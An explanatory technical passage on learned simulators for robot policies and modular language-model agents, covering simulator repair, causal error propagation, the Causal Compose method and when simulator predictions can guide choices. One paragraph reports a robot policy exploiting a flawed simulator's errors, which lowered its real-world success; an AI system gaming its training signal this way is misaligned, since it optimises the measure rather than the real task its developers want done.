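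GroundedDream repairs its simulator using recorded results. The simulator generates several seconds of video from a recorded series of actions, and a second network compares the whole sequence with what actually followed. The comparison uses features from V-JEPA 2, which emphasize how a scene changes more than its exact appearance. In the test with the moved bowl, the repaired simulator predicted a fall of 60 points, close to the actual 68.

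Training a policy inside a simulator is a harder test, because each round of training favors whatever behavior the simulator rewards. Yin and colleagues found that a policy trained in the demonstration-only simulator began to exploit the simulator's errors and its real-world success fell, while training in the simulator built from play data improved real-world success. Liu and colleagues ran 200 real-world trials per method over four tasks. The success rate was 31% before training in a simulator, 39% after training in the uncorrected simulator and 51% after training in the corrected one.

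### Simulators for agents built from modules

Some language-model agents work through separate modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* analyzes how a wrong prediction about one module spreads to others. In a linear system, the error in a later module is the first error times the total effect along all paths between the two modules. Suppose a hidden cause makes the payment prediction wrong by 2 units. If payment affects shipping directly with strength 0.5 and through a third module with strength 0.3, the shipping prediction is wrong by 1.6 units. If the second path has strength −0.3, the error is 0.4 units. A causal simulator therefore helps most when a hidden cause distorts the records and the paths pass the error on, and it loses this advantage when there is no hidden cause.

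The proposed method, Causal Compose, lets each module act, watches which others respond, and links the ones that do. To find all of |E| true links with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

log(|E|/δ) / (q · r)

trials per link, where q is the minimum chance that the intended action takes place and r is the minimum chance of detecting the response. For ten links and a 95% chance of finding them all, it needs 14 trials per link if q is 0.5 and r is 0.8, but 106 if r is only 0.1.

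This guarantee covers missing links but not false ones, because the rule in the theorem accepts a link after a single matching response. The method also treats the modules' ordinary actions as interventions. If a payment module acts because of a sale that also speeds up shipping, repeated trials will seem to confirm a link from payment to shipping that may not exist. Randomizing when the module acts would avoid this. In the paper's experiments, causal structure helped most with structured tools, where one module's state directly determines which actions are valid in another. In dialogue and stories, it helped when the agent received the relevant link in a form it could use for the decision.

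### When a simulator can guide a choice

The effects of the candidate actions must be identifiable, and engineers have to establish this from how the data was collected. Robot play has an advantage here over remote control by people, because the programs in PlayWorld chose actions using the robot's own cameras.

The data also has to cover the candidate actions. A planner can enforce this by leaving poorly covered actions out of its search, but it may then exclude the best one. In a plan with several steps, the data also has to cover the situations reached later in the plan.

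The predicted difference between the leading candidates must be larger than the simulator's likely error. If each predicted success rate may be wrong by 15 points, a choice between 80% and 40% is safe, but a choice between 62% and 60% is close to a guess. If doing nothing is an option, the predicted rate itself must also be accurate.

Because the search favors overrated actions, the winner needs a test on the real system before anyone relies on it, provided that a failure during the test would be tolerable. The test can be short. The careless grip has a predicted success rate of 80% but works only 30% of the time, so it would succeed in eight or more of ten real trials less than once in 600 tests. The engineers also choose the grip themselves in these trials, so a hidden reason behind the recorded choices cannot distort the result.
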